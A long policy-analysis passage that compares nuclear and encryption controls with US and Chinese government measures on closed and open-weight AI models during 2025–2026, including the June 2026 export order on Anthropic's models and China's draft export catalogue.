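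The CIA's worst mistake was about Soviet uranium supplies. In the winter of 1946–47 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year, and calcium that pure had no known use except in making uranium metal. Analysts calculated that the shipments could support production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They set the figure aside because it conflicted with their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, which was based on prewar geological surveys. But Steury writes that the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

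The Soviets also had help from spies in the Manhattan Project and captured German specialists, and they knew that a bomb would work. Gordin gives most weight to Stalin's power to strip factories from Eastern Europe and sacrifice civilian needs to the bomb without facing unrest. But he also finds that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the project more than the physics did. So denial delayed the Soviet bomb, although nobody can say by how much.

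The analysts' error could recur with AI. They thought they had cut off a rival's supply of a necessary material, so they judged the rival's progress by how much of the material they believed it had. An official who estimates a foreign laboratory's abilities from the chips it can legally buy may also be too confident, because the laboratory may have smuggled chips, rented them abroad or learned to manage with fewer.

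### What the Soviet test ended, and what it left standing

On 9 September 1949, the head of the CIA told Truman of unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific, according to Burr (2019). Truman announced the Soviet test two weeks later. The test ended the American monopoly on the bomb, but the United States stayed ahead for years, with a much larger arsenal and, in 1952, the first test of a hydrogen device. The president also kept command of the American arsenal, a power he had gained gradually.

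*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces the president's sole authority to order nuclear use to the days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Until then, Truman had done little more than let the military's plans for Hiroshima and Nagasaki go ahead. On 10 August 1945, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and the army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

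The 1946 Act didn't say who could order the use of a bomb. It gave custody of the weapons to the civilian Commission, which could make them only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. It also let the president decide when to transfer them to the armed forces. Since the military could not use bombs it did not have, this gave Truman control in practice. The armed forces repeatedly asked for custody. According to a record in the National Security Archive, Truman replied at a July 1948 meeting that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he meant to keep that responsibility.

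The rule was still unsettled in May 1948, when the secretary of the army asked who had the authority to order an atomic attack. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. One of its officials suggested that the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide together, according to *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"* in The President and the Bomb. That September the council's policy paper, NSC-30, gave the decision to the president alone. The wartime Quebec Agreement had also required Truman to get Britain's consent before using the bomb against a third country. The two governments had weakened that promise by early 1946, and the deal of January 1948 cancelled it.

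Truman's personal authority was therefore stronger just before the Soviet test than it had been in 1945, and the test did not reduce it. In 1950 his press office announced that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb's use, though The President and the Bomb points out that no such law existed. In 1951 Truman let the military have nine complete weapons, which went to Guam, but he kept the decision to use them. A U.S. State Department staff study (1952), written almost three years after the Soviet test, took for granted that the decision was the president's and dealt with how he could best get advice before making it.

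The Soviet bomb limited what a president could do abroad, because a rival could now strike back, but it changed little about who was in charge inside the United States. Truman's control at home rested on a statute that forbade private ownership, on physical custody, and on officials who accepted his orders, and Stalin's bomb changed none of these. Foreign open-weight models could do more to weaken a president's control at home, because Americans can download them but could not get a Soviet bomb.

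### Why few states built the bomb, and whether the reasons apply to a file

Most forecasters in the 1960s expected the bomb to spread widely. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have it by the 1970s. Only nine have it now. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's programme on nuclear weapons, explains in Asterisk that knowledge of how to build the bomb spread early, and even poor countries could build one if they were determined enough, as Pakistan and North Korea did. But he says most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it.

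The United States and the Soviet Union each protected allies that gave up the idea of building their own bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections. In Robichaud's account, the treaty was weak at first, but after India tested a bomb in 1974, exporters agreed on lists of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards. States that cheated risked sanctions and sometimes air strikes. Robichaud thinks a growing belief that respectable states do not build the bomb may have mattered more than any of these measures.

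These causes apply unevenly to AI. Inspectors can guard a bomb's ingredients because plutonium is limited and nobody can copy it, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied without using anything up. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. They matter most for training a new model, so limiting them could reduce the number of countries able to make one, but it would do much less to stop a country from running a model that someone else has trained and published.

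Reactors and enrichment plants are also large and distinctive, while a server running a language model looks like any other server. Robichaud thinks observers could find the biggest training centres, but would have trouble telling whether their owners were using them for good or ill. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare this with nuclear power. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium, the two steps that make bomb material, so inspectors can watch for those steps. There is no similar step that would let inspectors tell a chemist's use of a model from a poisoner's.

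Political choice is the most interesting of the three. Each government had to decide whether to build a bomb, pay for it and risk sanctions, and most chose not to. With open weights, one company's decision to publish makes the model available to every country at once. Governments also have less reason to refuse a language model, because tax offices, hospitals and armies can use one every day, while most governments have no everyday use for a nuclear weapon.

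Publishers of open models, however, might be as easy to influence as states that considered building nuclear weapons. A few companies, mostly Chinese, produce the strongest ones. If the American and Chinese governments agreed that releasing more models was too dangerous, as Washington and Moscow came to agree about the spread of the bomb in the 1960s, they could stop most new releases. Existing copies would survive but fall behind closed models over time. Guaranteed access to another country's models might also persuade some countries to do without their own, much as a military alliance persuaded West Germany to do without its own bomb. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models makes such a guarantee harder to believe.

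### The Progressive case

The limits of secrecy became clear in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked this out from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of how he got the information, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish it.

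The order held for six months. Meanwhile other people worked out much of the same information, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case because little was left to protect, and the magazine ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress information that a private person has worked out for himself.

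The case shows that a government struggles to keep an idea secret once several people can reach it independently. But a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium, precision engineering and a large organisation to build a hydrogen bomb, so control over materials could still work when secrecy failed. A published model differs because the file is the working product. Someone who downloads it needs a computer to run it, but does not have to rediscover or build anything.

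### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software raises the problem of copying more directly. It scrambles a message using a secret key, and the right key unscrambles it. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and someone without the key can try them all. Each extra bit doubles that work but adds almost none for the sender. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many (about 3 × 10^26), too many for any computer to try one by one.

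In the early 1990s the State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and a company needed a licence to export it. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. The department readily licensed mass-market products with 40-bit keys, but seldom stronger ones. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced an American version with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the international version in eight days, using idle time on computers he had access to.

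Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Friends put it on the internet, and users abroad soon had it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over whether he had exported munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book. Export rules restricted software on a disk but not books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

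Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech. The district judge agreed that source code is speech under the First Amendment and ruled that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved responsibility for most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but still required licences. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling for Bernstein by two votes to one. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion.

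The appeals court never issued a new ruling, because the government changed the rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government, although knowingly sending it to certain sanctioned countries remained illegal. In April a different appeals court ruled in law professor Peter Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code.

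Commercial pressure had a large part in ending the export controls, though Bernstein's case is often credited. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Members of Congress had also proposed laws to loosen the rules. The administration announced the change four months after Bernstein won in the appeals court, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of commercial pressure.

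The legal precedent is weaker for open weights than it may look. The withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case rested on the view that source code is a language programmers use to exchange ideas, and the judges were careful not to say that all software is expression. No one can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code. A publisher's lawyer could answer that researchers study weights and that publishing them communicates a scientific result. American courts have not settled the question, and for now export officials leave most published software alone under a separate rule.

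### What the state kept after 2000

The government gave up trying to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, but it kept other ways of reading people's messages. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could listen in. Police can also seize a phone or computer, where messages may be stored unencrypted, or order an email company to hand over whatever it stores. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption and the standards behind it. The American standards body later withdrew a random-number generator that researchers had suspected of containing a back door.

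The government failed to control encryption more directly at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held a copy of each key. Few people bought phones with the chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip while blocking the government's access, and the project faded.

Export controls also did harm that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak keys from the 1990s, which programmers had never removed. Americans were also at risk, although the rules were meant to weaken encryption only abroad.

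Encryption gave private people a stronger position against the state than open AI models are likely to give them. A cheap laptop can encrypt a message that all the government's computers together cannot break, because longer keys add far more computation for the attacker than for the user. With AI, a government's larger stock of computers remains an advantage even when everyone has the same model. Encryption programs also stay useful for longer. A good one from the 1990s could still protect messages decades later with long enough keys, whereas an old language model loses most of its value as better ones appear.

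### The two cases compared

| Meaning of control | Atomic bomb | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949 | The United States never had it alone, since foreign researchers and firms made their own |
| Denial | Uranium purchases and secrecy slowed the Soviets but did not stop them; later controls helped keep most states from building one | Licences weakened mass-market products abroad; determined users got strong encryption anyway |
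| Priority | The United States kept a larger arsenal after 1949 and tested a hydrogen device first | American agencies kept large codebreaking resources, but secrecy makes any lead hard to measure |
| Direction | The president kept sole command of the American arsenal | The government never controlled private use at home, but kept wiretaps, searches and secret methods |

Possession was the least durable form of control in both cases. The president's direction of the bomb lasted longest, but it depended on conditions that AI doesn't meet today. The government owned every weapon and all the enriched uranium and plutonium for making more. The Act let the Commission supply some of that material to private researchers and doctors, but never enough for a bomb. Private companies own most advanced AI models and the chips that run them. To command AI in the same way, a president would need a law like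 the 1946 Act or some other way to bring those companies under his orders. Open weights would make such a law less effective, because officials would have to find and seize copies as well as take over companies.

Encryption suggests that a government that has trouble controlling a file may still keep much of its power over the people who use it. The police did not need to ban PGP to search a suspect's computer. A government could likewise let citizens download any model and still punish particular uses of it.

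### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Writers disagree about how much the history of the atomic bomb can teach about controlling AI. Robichaud, in Asterisk, thinks it shows that a dangerous technology need not spread everywhere. He recommends starting with weak rules and strengthening them after warnings, as states did after India's nuclear test. He would focus on computing as the bottleneck, and hopes AI companies will develop norms of caution. He also admits that the comparison soon fails, because nuclear inspectors know what an accident or a diversion of material looks like, whereas experts do not agree on which AI activities are unsafe.

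AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has many more uses. No group of states can withhold an essential ingredient, because chips get smuggled, China may learn to make its own, and better methods can reduce the number needed. AI's value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. The article recommends working through existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and medicines, and treating export controls as a way to gain time.

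The third reason matters most for open weights. If even an old bomb is decisive, the first rival to get one ends the leader's advantage at once, as the Soviet Union did in important respects in 1949. If the value of AI rises gradually, a rival with last year's model is better off but still behind, so an open release can end the leader's sole possession of a model without ending its lead. The same writers allow that a future superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. In that case, the bomb might be a better comparison than it is now.

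Klyman and Piliero reject copying nuclear controls but keep part of the analogy. They note that private firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, so states have no monopoly to protect. They think governments can still limit who makes the most advanced models by controlling chips, but that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They therefore propose rules about behaviour. For example, Washington and Beijing could promise not to use AI in influence operations, as they promised in 2015 not to steal companies' secrets through hacking. They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the Americans shared the idea of electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviets.

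An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point finds the analogy partly useful, mainly for thinking about deterrence, but raises the problem of knowing when a rival has succeeded. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that proved the Soviet test, and some officials still refused to believe it. No comparable evidence would show that a rival had secretly built a superintelligence. An open release is easier to notice because the publisher announces it and anyone can test the model. A government can therefore know when it has lost sole possession of a published capability, but it may not know how far ahead a rival's unpublished models are.

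The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Those who find the analogy useful mostly want to control chips and the making of new models, while those who reject it mostly doubt that anyone can control finished models. Both positions fit the history of the two technologies. Controls on uranium and nuclear plants worked better than secrecy about ideas, and export licences failed to contain encryption programs that people had already published. Most of this debate, though, concerns the spread of AI from one state to another, and less of it concerns who would command AI inside a country. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly on the bomb but left the US government in command of its own weapons.

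## What governments have done about closed and open models since 2025

Truman controlled the atomic bomb under a law that made every weapon government property. No such law covers AI, and private companies own the frontier models. Even so, in June 2026 the Trump administration cut off all users' access to two of the strongest closed models with only a letter. US officials have since looked for ways to limit Chinese open-weight models, which they cannot shut off by letter, while the Chinese government has started to decide how its own labs may publish such models.

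### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions. The public could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards restricted its help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited group.

On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version. A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, or any company incorporated abroad. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm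 Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

BIS normally controls exports through published lists of goods, buyers and countries. It can act faster with an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously supply without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from selling to particular Chinese customers, and that public rules often follow. The Anthropic letter was broader than any before it. It also named only Anthropic, which said that other firms' models had the same weaknesses. Some observers suspected that the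 government was targeting the company, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, while its other models kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own machines. One day is too short to prepare such a release, so the order probably affected Z.ai's advertising more than the timing of the release.

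Around 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a few approved recipients (Kitson 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after sending it (Digital Policy Alert 2026, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Accounts differ about what happened to Mythos. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that officials eased the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but that Mythos remained limited to trusted American organisations. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic had never offered Mythos to the public and could keep its distribution narrow after the order ended.

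### Doubts about the legal basis

The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first is a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and officials did not explain which intelligence use the models made possible. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

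A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. This applies only if the company has released the technology. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable users send questions over the internet and get answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Giving them the weights would probably be a release.

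The department's best reply is that access can eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the original source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chat service one.

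Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop an item the rules already cover, such as a weapon part. The answer would clearly be released under this theory, because the user receives it. But officials required a licence for the two models as a whole, whatever a user asked.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It argued that neither the Act nor the regulations let officials treat access to a hosted model as a release, and that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some presidential powers. The department withdrew the order a week later. That left the court with much less to decide, so officials could send another such letter with no court ruling to stop them.

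The legal doubts made no practical difference in June. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the models came back when the department relented. A large company with American offices, staff and customers has good reasons to comply first and argue later, so the executive branch can block access to a closed model for some weeks even if its legal authority is weak.

### Who chooses the first users of a new model

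On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government early access to new models for testing. Companies could refuse, and they still chose who could use their models first. Anthropic had given a handful of partners an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

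By July, U.S. officials seemed to be taking over the choice of who could use new models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints a CNBC report in which two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies find and fix weaknesses in software. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving who got new models.

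A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private releases, that companies take part in its tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. CNBC named neither its sources nor the official, so its report is weaker evidence than a published rule would be. Both accounts could be true, since a legally voluntary request can still be hard to refuse, particularly for a company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

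If CNBC's sources were right, the executive had gained some priority in access to models as well as the power to deny it. Its agencies could test a model before anyone else outside the company had it, and officials could decide which hospitals, banks or software firms got it early. A president could use this arrangement to give his allies access before his opponents. There is no evidence that this happened, but neither the June order nor anything the White House published in July would have let outsiders find out.

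David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected to restrictions on American companies for a different reason. That same week the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which beat the American frontier models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote, "The rest of the world won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves ..." His remark is some evidence that a foreign model can make control at home politically harder. It's weak evidence that Kimi changed what the administration did, because the plan for testing closed models went ahead in August.

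### Why the same powers stopped at published weights

On 4 August White House staff met AI companies to discuss a framework for testing new models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would not apply to open-weight models. It would cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers would submit voluntarily. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the government could get access during the 30 days before release, and that it might review an open model later if the model's abilities rose sharply. The White House did not publish the framework, and companies may disagree with officials about which abilities count as the most advanced.

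The exemption makes sense if officials only want to test the strongest models, since open ones were still weaker, but it makes less sense as a way of managing risk. If testers find a fault in a closed model after its release, the company can repair or withdraw the model, as the June order showed. The developer of an open-weight model can only do this before publishing it. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

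The Biden administration had already made the same distinction between closed and open models. In January 2025 BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. A company would therefore have needed permission to send the weights of its best closed model to a data centre in some countries, but not to publish equally strong weights online.

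Trump's officials never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Harvard Law Review and others date the rescission to that announcement. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was itself a rule, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. This matters because agencies have to send their rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. BIS formally withdrew the rule only on 16 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the executive had in effect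 cancelled a regulation for eighteen months without following the procedure for changing one.

Published weights escape American export controls mainly because of section 734.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" when someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website. Most export rules then no longer cover it, so nobody needs a licence to send it to Brazil or show it to a foreign colleague. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exception too, but the claim would have been harder to make for Fable, because people can use a hosted model without being able to get a copy and pass it on.

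The Commerce Department wrote section 734.7 and could rewrite it. The section already makes an exception of some encryption software, a result of the disputes of the 1990s. If officials added model weights, publishers could sue and argue that posting weights is speech, a question that Daniel Bernstein's encryption case left unsettled. Until a court ruled, a company that wanted to avoid prosecution would probably withhold its release. Publishing open weights in the United States therefore depends more on each administration choosing to allow it, as all have so far, than on a right that courts have confirmed.

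Congress set a firmer limit on presidents in the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars them from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to regulate the import or export of informational materials, such as books and films. That Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings with foreign countries, companies and people, and the Treasury uses it for most of its sanctions. The amendment does not apply to the Export Control Reform Act, so it would not necessarily have stopped the June letter. It matters more for Chinese models, because it covers imports. If a president used emergency powers to keep Kimi's weights out of the United States, users could argue that a file of numbers that anyone may download is informational material, though no court has settled whether it is.

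The dispute over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is a precedent of sorts. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the Berman Amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the app. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell it or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The Berman Amendment is therefore useful protection against an executive monopoly only while Congress does not want the same thing as the president.

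### Washington and the Chinese open models

American officials began to discuss Chinese open models mainly as a matter of theft and dependence. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China of using distillation to take American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) quotes his slogan, "open source is not open season on American IP", and treats this as a trade complaint about unfair competition more than a safety argument.

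ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises a 20 July Axios report that US officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and public warnings about cybersecurity. These measures could discourage companies from using Chinese models without a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department also examined whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. Anyone supplying American goods or technology to a foreign organisation on that list needs a licence.

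Such a listing restricts what Americans send to a laboratory, such as chips, software or technical help. ChinaTechNews says it would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology, but downloading a file from a public website sends the laboratory nothing. A listing could still frighten companies away from a laboratory's models, and it would hurt a laboratory that depended on American suppliers, but it would not make the weights illegal to possess.

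The technology industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after publication and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a handful of closed models would leave a few providers in control of essential technology. They also ask officials to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use on their own models, from unlawful copying of closed ones.

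Accounts of who signed differ, most likely because organisations kept joining. Astral Codex Ten mentioned more than a hundred signatories, while Lawfare counted Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta plus more than 230 others. The version on Microsoft's website has about 270 names, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Several signatories sell the chips or rent out the computers on which open models run, and one, the delivery company DoorDash, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. These commercial interests are a reason not to treat the length of the list as independent support for the signatories' arguments, though they don't refute them.

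Outside the industry, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues against a ban by comparing AI models to electric cars. High American tariffs keep Chinese cars out, and the paper argues that they have raised prices and reduced choice for American buyers while Chinese firms took over other markets. The comparison works for the loss of customers abroad but is less helpful on security, because an AI model, unlike a car, can write software for a power company. On security, Brookings argues that advocates of restrictions offer little evidence of the threats they allege.

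The US administration has not settled on a policy. Its August 2026 national security technology strategy names fifteen critical technology areas, but Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the government had not put any open-weight laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models.

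In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Hindustan Times version describes the plan as a way to "name and shame" users without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, said its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models. Officials had taken no punitive action against any Chinese AI company.

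Later that month, the Republican staff of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models, after questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the report. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to thirty times as much per token when companies pay for them as a service. Uren finds the report vague about security because its warning, that normal testing might miss some risks, would apply to any AI system. He thinks its best idea is for the United States to support open models of its own.

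The price difference helps to explain why the administration has hesitated. A ban would raise costs for thousands of American companies at once, including some that signed the July letter. Here open weights have limited the executive through American businesses, rather than through citizens holding copies that officials cannot find, as in the exit argument. A president willing to annoy those businesses, or able to point to a serious attack, would be less constrained.

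### Beijing's hold on its own laboratories

Beijing has more direct power over the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that commerce officials had spent the previous month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The limits could have applied to closed, open-weight and unreleased models. Officials also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under national security law. According to Outlook India, the officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

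On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a formal proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. It would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a licence would be needed for models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or those that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage.

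These thresholds would cover the leading Chinese releases. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The term "important data" can also be interpreted broadly, since Chinese regulators define it as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

Officials then softened the proposal for open models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain, and that open-source projects would get automatic licences once they registered. The ministries took comments on the draft for a month, but one part took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies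 must already register before they license any of the 40 technologies abroad, sell ownership of one, or transfer control of one to a foreign entity. Earlier revisions of the catalogue had no such interim stage.

Under the draft, running a Chinese model on foreign servers counts as an export, but using one through a website, an app or a programming interface does not. The American order of June, by contrast, required a licence for access to a service even though the model's weights never left Anthropic's control.

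| Measure | Using the model as an online service | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Publishing new weights | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Not covered | Licence for the most advanced closed models | Not covered | Not covered |
| American order on Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Licence for any foreign person | Licence for any foreign person | Did not arise | Did not arise |
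| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Not covered | Licence above the thresholds, with some models forbidden | Registration and a promised automatic licence | Not covered |

The difference fits the two countries' positions. American companies earn most of their money from closed services, so the American government can withhold access to those services. Chinese companies reach the world largely by giving weights away. Beijing would rather foreigners depended on a service inside China, because it could later cut off the service but not weights they had already downloaded.

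On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The two leading laboratories went through registration within a week, and officials publicised the result, presumably to reassure foreign users. This is the clearest sign so far of how Beijing means to use the system, and it suggests that officials want to supervise open releases rather than stop them.

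With registration, a Chinese company must tell the state before it publishes weights if the technology is on the list, whereas an American company can publish under section 734.7 without asking anyone. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese officials are collecting information before they decide what to license. If they later made automatic licences discretionary, they could refuse a release, or delay it so that Chinese agencies could use the model for a few months before foreign governments got it. The strong claim that foreign weights will always be available would then depend on a Chinese ministry's consent. American and French publishers would still be free to release their own models, but the United States could withdraw that freedom from its companies too.

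Beijing has reasons not to use this power. Its companies gained foreign users because their models were free to copy and cheap to run, and a sudden halt would send those users to Amazon, Mistral or Nvidia. It would also look much like the American order that Z.ai exploited in June. Beijing might weigh these reasons differently if it came to believe that a Chinese model had abilities no other model had, so the pace of the most capable models affects what it will allow.

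### What officials can reach after publication

A government can most easily restrict its own purchasing. It can ban a model from ministries and military systems and write the same ban into supplier contracts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a rule for critical infrastructure that would extend such limits to private operators, many of which inspectors already visit for other purposes.

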